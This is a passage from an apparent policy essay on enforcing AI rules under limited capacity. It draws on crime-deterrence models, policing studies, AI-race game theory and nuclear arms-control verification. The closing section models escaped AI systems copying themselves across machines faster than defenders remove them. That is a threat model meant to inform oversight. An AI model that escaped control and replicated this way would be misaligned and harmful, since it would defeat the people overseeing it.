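The regulator in the larger example could likewise publish a list of the 100 developers and promise to fine the ten highest-placed violators. The first ten comply, so the regulator can use all ten fines to threaten the next ten. After eight rounds only 20 violators remain, fewer than the tipping point, and even random punishment would deter them. Kleiman called this dynamic concentration. It deters developers only if they can tell where they stand on the list.

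Warnings speed up the process. If more than 70 of the 100 developers believe a warning and comply, the remaining violators fall below the tipping point before the regulator has fined anyone. But if the regulator can handle only ten cases, threatening all 100 developers with certain punishment is a bluff. Kleiman warned that bluffing makes people less likely to believe later threats, including those from other agencies.

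Without a warning, people and companies can be slow to learn that enforcement has become stricter. A commuter who gets parking tickets on two successive days will suspect a change, because the chance of that would be only 1% if the daily risk were still 10%. A developer that faces one enforcement decision a year would need two years to collect the same evidence. Announcing stricter enforcement, and having a record of following through, therefore matter more in AI regulation than in parking.

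Kleiman and Kilmer also ran simulations in which people learn from experience. *Crime - punishment simulator*, by the programmer samil, quotes the rules of the version in Kleiman's book. A probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer starts with a different probability of violating, which rises after each unpunished violation and falls after each punishment. Concentrating on selected people reduced violations with less punishment than choosing violators at random, especially when the officer gave warnings first. Under these rules, punishment makes people behave better by assumption, so the simulations can compare enforcement strategies but can't show that any would work on real offenders.

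The same arithmetic explains why Kleiman (2009) argues in *When Brute Force Fails*, the book that grew out of his report, that authorities who try to punish everything punish late and sporadically and end up controlling almost nothing. Severe penalties make this worse because they take longer to impose and use up capacity on a few offenders.

A strict regulator can lose control of a rule that was working. Suppose 20 of the 100 developers are skipping the required tests. Each has a 50% chance of a fine, so fewer developers are skipping them over time. The regulator then decides to punish late paperwork as well, and 20 other developers are late. If it still picks ten cases at random, the chance of a fine for skipping the tests drops to 25% and the expected fine to $750,000. Skipping the tests becomes profitable again, and more developers do it. Kleiman's alternative was "targeted zero tolerance",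 in which the authorities choose a few violations, say clearly which ones, and punish every case.

### When violations spread by contact

People can also learn to break rules from one another, whatever the regulator is doing. McMillon, Simon and Morenoff (2014), in *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime*, adapted equations that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Their simplest model divides a population into people who are not criminally active, people who are, and people in prison. Contact with active criminals draws others into crime. Criminals stop when they give it up by themselves or go to prison, although some return to crime after their release. The number of people whom one criminal draws in before stopping is

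R = rate of recruitment / (rate of giving up + rate of imprisonment × share who stay out of crime).

Crime dies out if R is below one. If R is above one, the share of people outside prison who are criminally active settles at 1 − 1/R. Suppose the yearly rates are 0.6 for recruitment, 0.2 for giving up and 0.3 for imprisonment, and half of those released stay out of crime. Then R is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 1.7, and 42% of people outside prison are criminally active. The authorities could bring R below one by raising the rate of imprisonment from 0.3 to just over 0.8, or by raising the rate of giving up from 0.2 to just over 0.45. The second increase is half as large because half of those imprisoned return to crime.

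The length of prison sentences does not affect the threshold, although longer sentences fill the prisons. In a more detailed version of the model, imprisoning more first-time offenders can increase crime if most of them reoffend. McMillon and colleagues also considered people who turn to crime without contact with offenders. Crime then never disappears, but the same threshold separates a low level from a high one.

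In Kleiman's model, a temporary crackdown that pushes violations below the tipping point has a lasting effect, because the regulator's normal staff can then keep up. In the contagion model, the long-run crime level depends only on the rates, so if imprisonment returns to 0.3 after a successful crackdown, crime climbs back to 42%. A regulator therefore needs to know whether companies cheat because it is overloaded or because they copy each other, for instance by hiring a rival's staff or using its published methods. Temporary staff can solve the overload, but copying calls for a permanent change.

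McMillon and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and they assumed that everyone is equally likely to be drawn into crime. Neither model shows how real offenders behave, so the case for concentrating enforcement has to be based on what happened when police tried it.

### What happened when police tried strictness

The best-known argument for punishing minor offences is the broken windows theory, which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling published in 1982. They argued that graffiti, public drinking and abandoned buildings frighten residents into withdrawing from public life, which attracts serious criminals. Kleiman suggested an explanation based on swamping, in which robbers take disorder as a sign that the police are overstretched.

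The theory became famous through New York, where the rate of arrests for minor offences rose by 55% between 1993 and 2013 while violent crime fell by about 72%. The city was also changing how it managed its police, the economy was improving and imprisonment was rising, so researchers' estimates of how much the arrests reduced crime range from a lot to not at all.

Studies that compare places with and without a programme give a clearer answer. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, found 56 such studies containing 59 tests, 12 of which were randomised trials. In 39 tests, police worked with residents and other agencies to fix the conditions behind recurring problems, for example by making landlords clean up troubled buildings. The other 20 tested aggressive order maintenance, also known as zero-tolerance policing, in which police make more stops and arrests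 for minor offences.

Fifty-four of the tests had enough data to be combined. Problem-solving left crime about 25% lower than in the comparison areas, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 35%. The paper reports this as a 33.1% reduction because it measures how much higher crime was in the comparison areas. Aggressive order maintenance left crime about 9% lower, but the interval runs from 23% lower to 8% higher, so the result is not statistically significant. It may have a modest benefit that the 19 tests could not detect. The two intervals also overlap, so the evidence that problem-solving works is stronger than the evidence that it works better than aggressive order maintenance.

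The College of Policing's *Zero-tolerance policing*, a summary for British police forces, gives the results of the 19 tests of aggressive enforcement. One found a significant fall in crime, two found a significant rise, and 16 found no significant effect.

Some studies did find that strict enforcement reduced crime. Police in 80 Colombian cities increased "broken windows" arrests at selected locations, and crime fell significantly compared with other locations. Heavy patrols against street drug dealing had a similar result in one neighbourhood of Newark, New Jersey. But a randomised trial in three Californian towns found no effect on crime or on residents' fear of it. Braga and colleagues discuss the Colombian study as evidence on aggressive enforcement, but the College of Policing lists no Colombian study among the tests of that approach, so the average for those tests may leave out one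 of the most favourable results.

Wilson and Kelling replied to their critics that the theory had never required mass arrests and that they had never used the term "zero tolerance". They saw tackling disorder as part of community policing. If they are right, the disappointing results from tests of aggressive enforcement count against what many police forces did in the theory's name, but not against the theory itself.

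These studies did not measure whether the police were overloaded, so they test swamping only indirectly, but they lend some support to concentrating enforcement. Programmes aimed at small areas with a lot of crime cut it by about 30%, compared with 12% for programmes covering whole neighbourhoods or police districts. In the 22 tests with enough data on neighbouring areas, crime there also fell, by about 19%, so it did not simply move next door.

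AI developers may be more mobile than street criminals, since a company can rent computing power in another country. In *To catch a thief*, Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026) model offenders who choose where to offend. The best policy in their model, given a fixed budget, is to spread police in proportion to the value of criminal opportunities in each area. A regulator that concentrates on one place or one kind of company would therefore have to watch for violators moving elsewhere.

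### Warning the most active offenders

The closest real-world equivalent of dynamic concentration is focused deterrence. Police identify the gangs or individuals responsible for much of the violence, meet with them, and tell them exactly what will happen if it continues. They may punish a whole gang for one member's shooting, so that the others have a reason to restrain him. The programmes also offer job training, housing help and drug treatment, and community members urge them to stop the violence.

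*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, all but one from the United States. Nineteen reported at least one noteworthy reduction in crime, and the average effect was moderate. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects and those aimed at open-air drug markets the smallest, partly because police often had trouble carrying out the drug-market programmes.

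None of the 24 evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous designs found smaller effects. Police tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. "At least one" reduction is also an easy standard to meet, since a study that tracks ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22% chance of finding a significant fall in at least one of them by luck. Because the programmes combine threats with help, the evaluations can't isolate the effect of the threats. The results are encouraging for Kleiman's approach, but they are far from proof that selective warnings can tip a whole population into compliance.

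### A dozen developers and thousands of deployers

Swamping requires more violators than the authorities can handle, so it is much less of a danger where a rule binds only a few companies. In the earlier example of the EU's AI Act, a developer with $50 billion in revenue stood to gain $500 million and faced a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, again three times the gain. If a dozen such developers all cheated and the regulator could complete five cases a year, each would face a 42% chance of punishment and an expected fine of $625 million. That is more than the $500 million gain, so violating would not pay and full violation would no longer be stable.

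The tipping point depends on how many cases the regulator can finish. The European Commission has 36 evaluation staff, enough to assign three to each of a dozen developers, but a large company can contest a fine for years. If one case occupied the whole unit for a year, the tipping point would be three violators, and four developers cheating at once could overwhelm the unit.

Companies that deploy AI systems are far more numerous. If all 3,000 of them were violating the rules and the ratio of fine to gain were the same, a regulator that chose cases at random would need to complete more than 1,000 a year to get out of that state. Automated checks of the kind O'Keefe and Frazier propose would help most here, because they could increase capacity without more staff. Regulators could also follow the gang programmes by holding a model's provider responsible for its customers' violations. That would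 reduce thousands of cases to a few, as long as the customers don't run open-weight models on their own hardware.

Experience with economic sanctions suggests spreading enforcement rather than concentrating it. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States can't penalise every firm that violates its sanctions, and recommends penalising a wide variety of them, large and small, to deter as many violations as possible. This makes sense when most firms comply and the aim is to stop any group from feeling safe, but when most firms are in breach, it spreads penalties too thinly to persuade anyone to comply. A regulator could start by concentrating enforcement and switch to penalising a broad sample of violators once violations are rare.

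### Complying only while rivals do

A developer may also break a rule because it expects its competitors to. Researchers have studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members copy the strategies that earn the most. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams race to build an AI product and choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, so careful teams may abandon them once they see careless rivals pulling ahead. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) gives a later account of the model that includes teams that take precautions only if the others have done so in the past.

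*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives the conditions under which carelessness takes over. Let a careless team work v times as fast as a careful one, and let r be the probability that its carelessness ends in a disaster that costs it everything it has won. If the winner's prize is worth 1 and smaller gains along the way don't matter, the teams can expect the following payoffs for each unit of time a careful team's race would take:

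| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 1/2 | 0 |
| Careless team | v(1 − r) | v(1 − r)/2 |

Two careful teams do better than two careless ones when r is above 1 − 1/v. But a team that thinks its rival is as likely to be careless as careful will take precautions only when r is above 1 − 1/(3v). If carelessness makes a team 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between the two thresholds, carelessness spreads even though both teams would be better off if both were careful.

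Within that range, a team's choice can depend on how sure it is that its rival will be careful. From the payoffs above, a team that knows its rival is careful gains by staying careful too if r is above 1 − 1/(2v), or 67%. Between 67% and 78%, teams therefore comply only if they trust each other to do the same. This produces two stable outcomes, compliance and cheating, as in Kleiman's model, but without an overloaded regulator. Inspections that reassure each developer about its rivals could prevent violations here even if they never led to a fine. Between 33% and 67%, reassurance isn't enough, because a team would exploit a rival it knew to be careful. Deterring it would take a penalty or the prospect of the rival retaliating in later rounds, which becomes a weaker deterrent as the race nears its end.

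Penalising every careless team can do harm in these models, because below 33% the teams are better off taking the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that penalising only teams that voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke the promise greatly reduced careless development where it was harmful, without suppressing useful innovation elsewhere. However, a developer can decline to promise. A voluntary scheme could still be useful for ordinary product risks, but it gives no protection against a catastrophic project whose leaders never sign. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds that compliance may be difficult or even impossible to monitor, which would undermine both penalties and reassurance.

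Rewards are another way to reduce widespread violation. *First carrot, then stick* finds that an institution with a limited budget for incentives does best by rewarding those who comply while they are rare, then punishing violators once compliance is common, because a fixed sum has more effect on each person when fewer people share it. In the earlier example, 100 developers each save $1 million by violating. Suppose the regulator can distribute a fixed total of rewards or penalties among them. If all are violating, deterring them by punishment alone takes just over $100 million. Rewarding the compliers until they number 50, then punishing the remaining violators, takes just over $50 million. Paying companies to obey safety rules would be unpopular, but the payments end once compliance is common.

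### Offences that happen only once

Regulators and violators cannot learn by trial and error when a violation could end in an irreversible catastrophe. Police, by contrast, can compare crime before and after a crackdown, and people can learn from punishment because they get another chance to offend. Evolutionary models also assume repetition, since populations in them copy the winners of many earlier races.

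Dynamic concentration leaves most violations in place while the authorities deal with a few. In the example with 100 developers, suppose that each round takes three months and that the ten targeted developers comply immediately. The number still in breach falls from 90 in the first round to 20 in the eighth, which adds up to 110 developer-years of violation over the two years. That may be acceptable for a testing rule if breaking it does limited harm and near-total compliance follows. But if each developer-year of violation carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of one during the campaign would be 67%.

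The regulator then has to start with the actors that could do the most harm. If only five of the 100 developers have enough compute to build a catastrophic system, a regulator that can handle ten cases can cover all five from the first day and leave the others for later. Even then, a guaranteed penalty would deter only developers who fear it. To stop those who don't, the regulator has to discover their forbidden projects before they are finished.

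## Arms control: detecting a violation in time to respond

Governments have been looking for each other's hidden weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age, and they learned to sign treaties without expecting to find every one. They settled on a standard that requires finding any violation large enough to matter in time to respond, though smaller ones may go undetected.

### From total control to "adequate" verification

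In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority take charge of atomic energy everywhere. The United States would hand over its programme in stages, as the authority's controls began to work. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Americans saw promises without controls as empty, while Soviet officials saw inspections without disarmament as spying. Both sides had a point, since the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy aim its missiles.

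Insisting on thorough inspection could also be a way to avoid an agreement. During the first talks on limiting long-range missiles, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of success.

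The missile treaties of the 1970s relied mainly on satellites for verification, and nobody could claim that satellites would reveal every violation. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that officials spoke of "adequate" verification and expressed it as a level of confidence, from high to very low. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty in 1979 with the practical test of whether the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

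President Reagan's officials thought this too weak. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, demanded the ability to detect any violation, and the administration began calling for "effective" rather than "adequate" verification. *The Verification Issue*, published in 1987 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the assumption that small violations were irrelevant and cited a new Soviet missile and a missile-tracking radar as breaches that mattered.

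The Reagan administration then had to defend a treaty of its own, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, told the Senate that effective verification meant that if the Soviets exceeded the treaty's limits in a "militarily significant" way, the United States could detect it in time to respond and deny them the benefit, according to Fetter and Oelrich in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*. The administration still used its new term, "effective", but had returned to Brown's test.

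SIPRI had already concluded from nearly forty years of experience that no other standard could work, because treating every breach as equally important creates political tensions that a treaty can't survive. For example, Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls the radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia a clear violation of the treaty limiting missile defences, but says it would not have helped the Soviets much in shooting down American missiles. Hafemeister, a physicist, had worked on these treaties for the Senate committee that reviewed them. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation were right that the Soviets cheated, but this case doesn't show that the cheating put the United States at risk.

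### Detection, response and breakout

Nitze's standard amounts to an inequality. A violation is tolerable if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until other countries know about it. Response time is the time from then until their countermeasures work. Breakout time is how long the violator needs, from the start of the violation, to gain an advantage that others can't undo. If a country needs 24 months to build an illegal missile force and its rivals need 12 months to deploy a counterweight, the rivals must detect the violation within 12 months. If they could respond in three months, they would have up to 21 months to detect it.

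Detection time depends partly on luck. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month, the chance that they miss it for 12 months is 0.9^12, or 28%. This is q, the chance that a violation escapes reactive suppression for long enough to do its damage. If inspectors have 21 months instead of 12, q falls to 11%. To reach the same q in 12 months, they would have to raise their monthly chance of detection to about 17%.

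Governments can therefore make up for weak inspection by preparing their response in advance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for the US Congress, lists several legal ways to prepare. A country can keep developing weapons that would counter a breakout, or maintain factories able to build more than the treaty allows. It can also deploy mobile missiles that are hard to destroy in a first strike, so a cheater gains less from extra weapons.

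The standard leaves room for many small violations. In 1992 James Baker, then secretary of state, added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, since a country could gain something from a series of them even if each stayed below the threshold. Hafemeister describes the six INF violations that the US government listed. For instance, the Soviets left two missiles at a base from which they should have removed them, and for ten days in March 1990 they refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. He judges none of the six militarily significant and blames most of them on sloppiness and disagreement about procedures. Meanwhile the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles, a reduction the US would have given up if it had abandoned the treaty over the first breach.

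### Fifty hidden missiles

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Photointerpretation and Image Processing* (1991), citing Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, gives 50 hidden missiles as a threshold of military significance for the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. That is about 8% of the 654 SS-20s that the Soviets declared and destroyed.

The office calculated how hard it would be to find 50 mobile launchers from the air. The Soviets could put them anywhere in about 5 million square miles and could hide them in woods or shelters. An aircraft that searched a strip one mile wide and 1,000 miles long would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one. The chance that 229 such flights would all miss is 0.99^229, or 10%, so together they would have a 90% chance of detecting the force. If the Soviets had hidden only five launchers, the same flights would miss them all about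 80% of the time.

Those figures are for a force already in place. Nitze's standard requires detection before the violator benefits, which is much harder. If the Soviets added one launcher a week and the Americans flew once a week, each flight would have an average of only 25 launchers to find. The Americans would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one before the force was complete. Raising that to 90% would take about nine flights a week.

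Flights that find nothing are still informative. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 5% chance that there are 50 hidden launchers, a 70% chance that there are five, perhaps because the Soviets have lost track of a few, and a 25% chance that there are none. After 229 flights without a sighting, the probability of 50 falls below 1%, while the probability of five barely moves, from 70% to 69%. A more distrustful analyst who started with a 30% chance of 50 launchers would end at about 5%. The search is poor at ruling out five launchers, but it still meets the standard because it is good at ruling out 50, the violation that matters.

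If the flights see one launcher, the first analyst should put the chance of a force of five at about 92% and the chance of a force of 50 at about 8%. The sighting proves that the Soviets are cheating, but it is weak evidence that the cheating is dangerous.

The office also expressed the harm in dollars so that Congress could compare surveillance with other uses of the money. For illustration, it assumed that each missile the United States never found would do $500 million of harm, and that each one it found and countered would do $200 million. On the first analyst's estimates, the expected harm without any flights is $3 billion. If one sighting were enough for the United States to counter the whole force, 229 flights would reduce that harm by about $890 million, so they would be worth making if they cost no more than $3.9 million each. This applies Becker's reasoning to missiles, and it works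 only if the harm can be priced. The office concedes that credible estimates of the cost of a treaty violation could range from close to zero to close to infinity.

### A tolerance measured in kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make bombs. It concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest part of making a weapon. For each kind of material, it sets two written tolerances. The significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, and the timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that this amount is missing.

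| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals allow more time for material that needs more work before it can be used in a bomb. A country would have to extract the plutonium from spent fuel or enrich the uranium further, either of which takes months.

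Neither tolerance is especially cautious. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg leaves only a modest allowance for manufacturing losses. The IAEA estimates that a country with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb components in seven to ten days, so a monthly check might reveal the missing plutonium only after the first bomb was ready. The goals make sense if the prospect of early discovery deters governments, or if one bomb wouldn't give a country a lasting advantage. They would not be strict enough for a material whose first use was catastrophic.

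### What a sample of inspections can find

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they often visit a selection of sites. How much they will find depends on how widely the violation is spread. Suppose there are 100 sites, and inspectors visit 20 that they choose at random. If ten of the sites are in breach, the first escapes inspection with probability 80/100, the second with probability 79/99, and so on. The probability that all ten escape is

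(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) = 9.5%.

The inspectors therefore find the violation about 90% of the time.

| Sites in breach, out of 100 | Chance that 20 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |

A violation at a single site is the hardest to find. The inspectors would have to visit 90 sites for a 90% chance of catching it in one round. The cheater will put the whole violation at one site if it fits. Sampling is therefore much better suited to violations that need many sites, such as a large missile force, than to violations that fit in one building.

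Repeating the inspections helps if there is enough time. If the inspectors choose a new random set of 20 sites every month, they have a 93% chance of finding a single bad site within a year, but only a 49% chance within three months. The programme could therefore be adequate against a violator who needs a year but not against one who needs three months.

The arithmetic also assumes that the inspectors' list is complete and that they recognise a violation when they see one. New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, addressed the first assumption by requiring each country to declare its weapons and where it kept them. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to check those declarations, according to Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*. But inspectors who choose only from declared sites will never visit a secret one.

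### When the permitted number falls to zero

A hidden stockpile matters more as the legal ones shrink. The table shows what 50 secret warheads would add to a country's permitted arsenal.

| Permitted warheads | What 50 hidden warheads would add |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | Less than 1% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 0 | The world's only nuclear arsenal |

The first row is the limit the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in the 1991 START treaty. The treaty's counting rules let each side legally deploy several thousand more warheads, so 50 hidden ones would hardly have mattered.

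Errors in the records become more important too. Acton (2011), in *Verification Challenges*, says that hidden warheads and hidden bomb material are the biggest obstacle to verifying disarmament, because warheads are small, easy to move and easy to shield. Inspectors could compare how much material a country has produced with how much it now holds, but Acton expects some discrepancy even in an honest country. If a country has made 100 tonnes of plutonium and its records are accurate to within 1%, up to a tonne is in doubt, or 125 significant quantities. That amount matters little while the country has thousands of legal warheads, but it could be a serious problem once it claims to have none.

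Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that nobody can say in advance whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be significant, or whether a day's or a year's warning would be timely, because that depends on what else protects the other countries. Strong missile defences or firm promises to defend any threatened country would make a small hidden force less useful. Countries could also stay ready to rebuild their own weapons within weeks. This would shorten their response time, but it would also shorten a cheater's breakout time. Fetter points out that it would make cheating harder to detect too, because the factories and materials would be legal.

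Fetter and Oelrich later argued that one hidden bomb would not be decisive even if every other country had disarmed. A government can't threaten anyone with a weapon whose existence is secret, and revealing it would bring sanctions, military action and rearmament. To withstand this response, the cheater would need dozens of warheads to attack the air bases and ships that others would use against it, or to stop them from rebuilding their own arsenals. It would need dozens more to allow for malfunctions, defences and losses to a surprise attack. They concluded that a militarily significant violation would involve between several dozen and a hundred deliverable weapons.

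Fetter and Oelrich also estimate that the cheater would have only "perhaps six months to two years" after revealing its arsenal before others rebuilt theirs. On this view, a stockpile can stay hidden for years without doing harm, so the relevant period starts when the cheater tries to use it. If the cheater can't gain anything lasting in that period, the inequality holds even though detection was late.

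They support this with about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed side prevailed in three-quarters of them, but Fetter and Oelrich find no case in which the weapons clearly had a significant influence on the outcome. Overwhelming conventional strength is enough to explain all but one of the successes. Nuclear-armed countries also lost to weaker opponents, as France and the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

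The evidence is weaker than it looks, because when the stronger army also has the bomb and wins, the result can't show how much each contributed. Fetter and Oelrich acknowledge that the count leaves out any crisis that nuclear weapons prevented, and that a disarmed world would differ from the one they studied. After the first Soviet test in 1949, a country that used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear opponent also had to consider how another nuclear power would react, which a cheater in a disarmed world would not have to do, at least for the first few months. The closest parallel to the cheater's position is the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949. That period includes the Berlin crisis of 1948, the one case that conventional strength can't explain.

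The count also begins after the Second World War, so it omits the only time a country used nuclear weapons. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, since Japan was already losing badly and the Soviet Union had just attacked it, but two weapons may have been enough to matter. Six months is also a long time in a war. Iraq occupied Kuwait in two days in 1990, and a nuclear-armed occupier would have been much harder to remove.

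Their argument still gives reason to think that a single hidden bomb is less likely to be a disaster. They also make an argument that doesn't depend on past crises. Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist and could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, so a ban with imperfect verification needs only to be safer than that. Whether a remaining violation is tolerable depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without the rule.

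### What inspectors have caught and missed

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well verification systems for nuclear treaties had worked, to judge whether governments could verify rules on AI chips. He divides the treaties into those that stop the spread of weapons, those that limit US and Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. The strongest widely used system in each group has had no known major failure. At most a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected each of those attempts.

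That is encouraging, but a few attempts are weak evidence. A system that caught only half of all cheaters would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also leaves out any cheaters who were never found.

The earlier systems did worse. IAEA inspectors originally concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Ifft notes that inspectors discovered most of Iraq's illegal work only after the 1991 Gulf War gave them access, and that a dissident group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment. According to Baker, all the weapons programmes behind the undeclared facilities were exposed or abandoned before they produced a bomb. In Iraq, however, this was largely luck, because it happened after the government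 invaded a neighbour and lost.

Governments strengthened the inspection system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb undetected. Countries that accept the newer rules, the Additional Protocol, must declare more sites, and inspectors can investigate suspicious places much more easily. Baker finds that all the strongest systems replaced weaker ones in this way. Governments could learn from the failure in Iraq because it was discovered before Iraq had a bomb.

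Whether the record is clean also depends on which violations count as major. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The United States had not known they were there, and the treaty's verification system, one of the strongest of its time, had not revealed them. The Soviets had supplied 72 of the missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and had not declared them. They said they had made the transfers before the treaty took effect, but the US government called the episode a probable violation. Seventy-two is more than the threshold of 50 for the SS-20, although the SS-23 had a much shorter range and the missiles belonged to countries outside the treaty.

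Even good verification systems last only as long as governments let inspectors in. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, calls the challenges now facing arms control unprecedented.

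### After detection, what?

In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery deters a government from breaking a treaty only if the government expects to lose more from the response than it gains from the violation. In Becker's terms, even a high chance of detection does not deter if the penalty is zero. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought democracies would often find reasons not to respond, because the evidence might be ambiguous and rearming would be expensive and unpopular.

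Later experience has mostly supported him. Ifft calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Governments and agencies have also been reluctant to investigate. Acton reports that by 2011 the IAEA had formally requested only one special inspection of a suspicious site, in North Korea in 1993, and that North Korea refused. The agency didn't request one in Syria despite very strong evidence that Syria had built a secret reactor. In the first 14 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country used its right to demand an inspection of another, partly because it might face retaliatory demands and partly because the inspectors might find nothing. Acton recommends making such inspections routine, so that asking for one is no longer an accusation.

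Acton also believes that imperfect verification can be enough if the response to a violation is swift, certain and effective, but he says responses so far have not been. Christopher Ford, a former US official who worked on arms control, goes further in *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* (2021). He sees little point in good verification, or in having a treaty at all, if nobody is willing to act on a violation.

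The INF Treaty's last years show what can happen when a government detects a serious violation and has no good response. According to US officials, Russia began testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States depended on its intelligence agencies. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied the accusation and was deploying the missile by 2017. The United States tried diplomacy, then imposed sanctions on companies that had worked on the missile and began research on its own. None of this persuaded Russia to give up the weapon, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

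The accusation came about three years before deployment, so late detection wasn't the main problem. The United States could also tolerate the result, because it already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and leaving the treaty freed it to build ground-launched ones. Matching a violation can restore a military balance, but it wouldn't help against a forbidden AI system that its own developers might lose control of, because a second system would only add to the danger.

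## How fast AI systems can copy themselves, and whether removal can keep up

Arms inspectors could tolerate a few hidden missiles partly because a missile can't make more missiles. An AI system is a set of computer files, so if it can break into or rent other machines, it could install copies of itself there. One escaped system would become many if the copies multiplied faster than people found and removed them. Whether removal can keep up therefore depends on the reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for diseases and which appeared above in a model of how crime spreads.

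### Copies made before removal

For a self-copying AI, the reproduction number R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. If each copy makes b new copies a day and survives for D days on average, then

R = b × D.

Suppose each copy makes one new copy every 10 days, so b is 0.1. If removal takes 5 days, R is 0.5. One escaped system leads on average to half a copy, then a quarter of a copy, and so on. The total, counting the original, is

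1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2.

If removal takes 20 days, R is 2, so each generation of copies is twice as large as the last. Growth continues until the system runs out of machines to occupy.

Defenders have little warning as they approach the threshold. An escape leads to about 10 copies in all if copies are removed after 9 days, and about 100 if they are removed after 9.9 days. If copying and removal both happen at random moments, a single escape with R at 2 still has a 50% chance of dying out. A regulator who has seen two such escapes die out might wrongly conclude that removal is fast enough, but the chance that ten would all die out is only about 0.1%.

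R also doesn't measure how fast the copies multiply. If each copy makes a new one every 10 days and is removed after 20, the number of copies doubles about every two weeks. If each makes a new one every 10 hours and is removed after 20 hours, R is still 2, but the number doubles every 14 hours. At the faster rate, a single copy that escaped on a Friday evening would on average become more than 20 by Monday morning.

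A low R is enough only if the copies do limited harm before they are removed. If R is 0.5 and each copy is removed after 5 days, an escape still gives the system about ten days of running time in total across all its copies. That may be tolerable if the system sends spam, but it would not be if the system could do irreversible damage within hours.

### How many machines can go unprotected

Epidemiologists write R₀ for the reproduction number in a population where nobody is protected. If only a share u of the machines that a copy tries are unprotected, it makes u × R₀ new copies instead of R₀. Spread dies out when u × R₀ is below one, so the tolerable share of unprotected machines is

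u < 1/R₀.

The remaining share, 1 − 1/R₀, is the herd immunity threshold. Once that share of a population is immune to a disease, the disease dies out even though some people have no protection.

| Example | R₀ | Tolerable unprotected share |
|---|---|---|
| One copy every 10 days, removed after 20 days | 2 | 50% |
| Smallpox, roughly | 5 | 20% |
| One copy a day, removed after 10 days | 10 | 10% |
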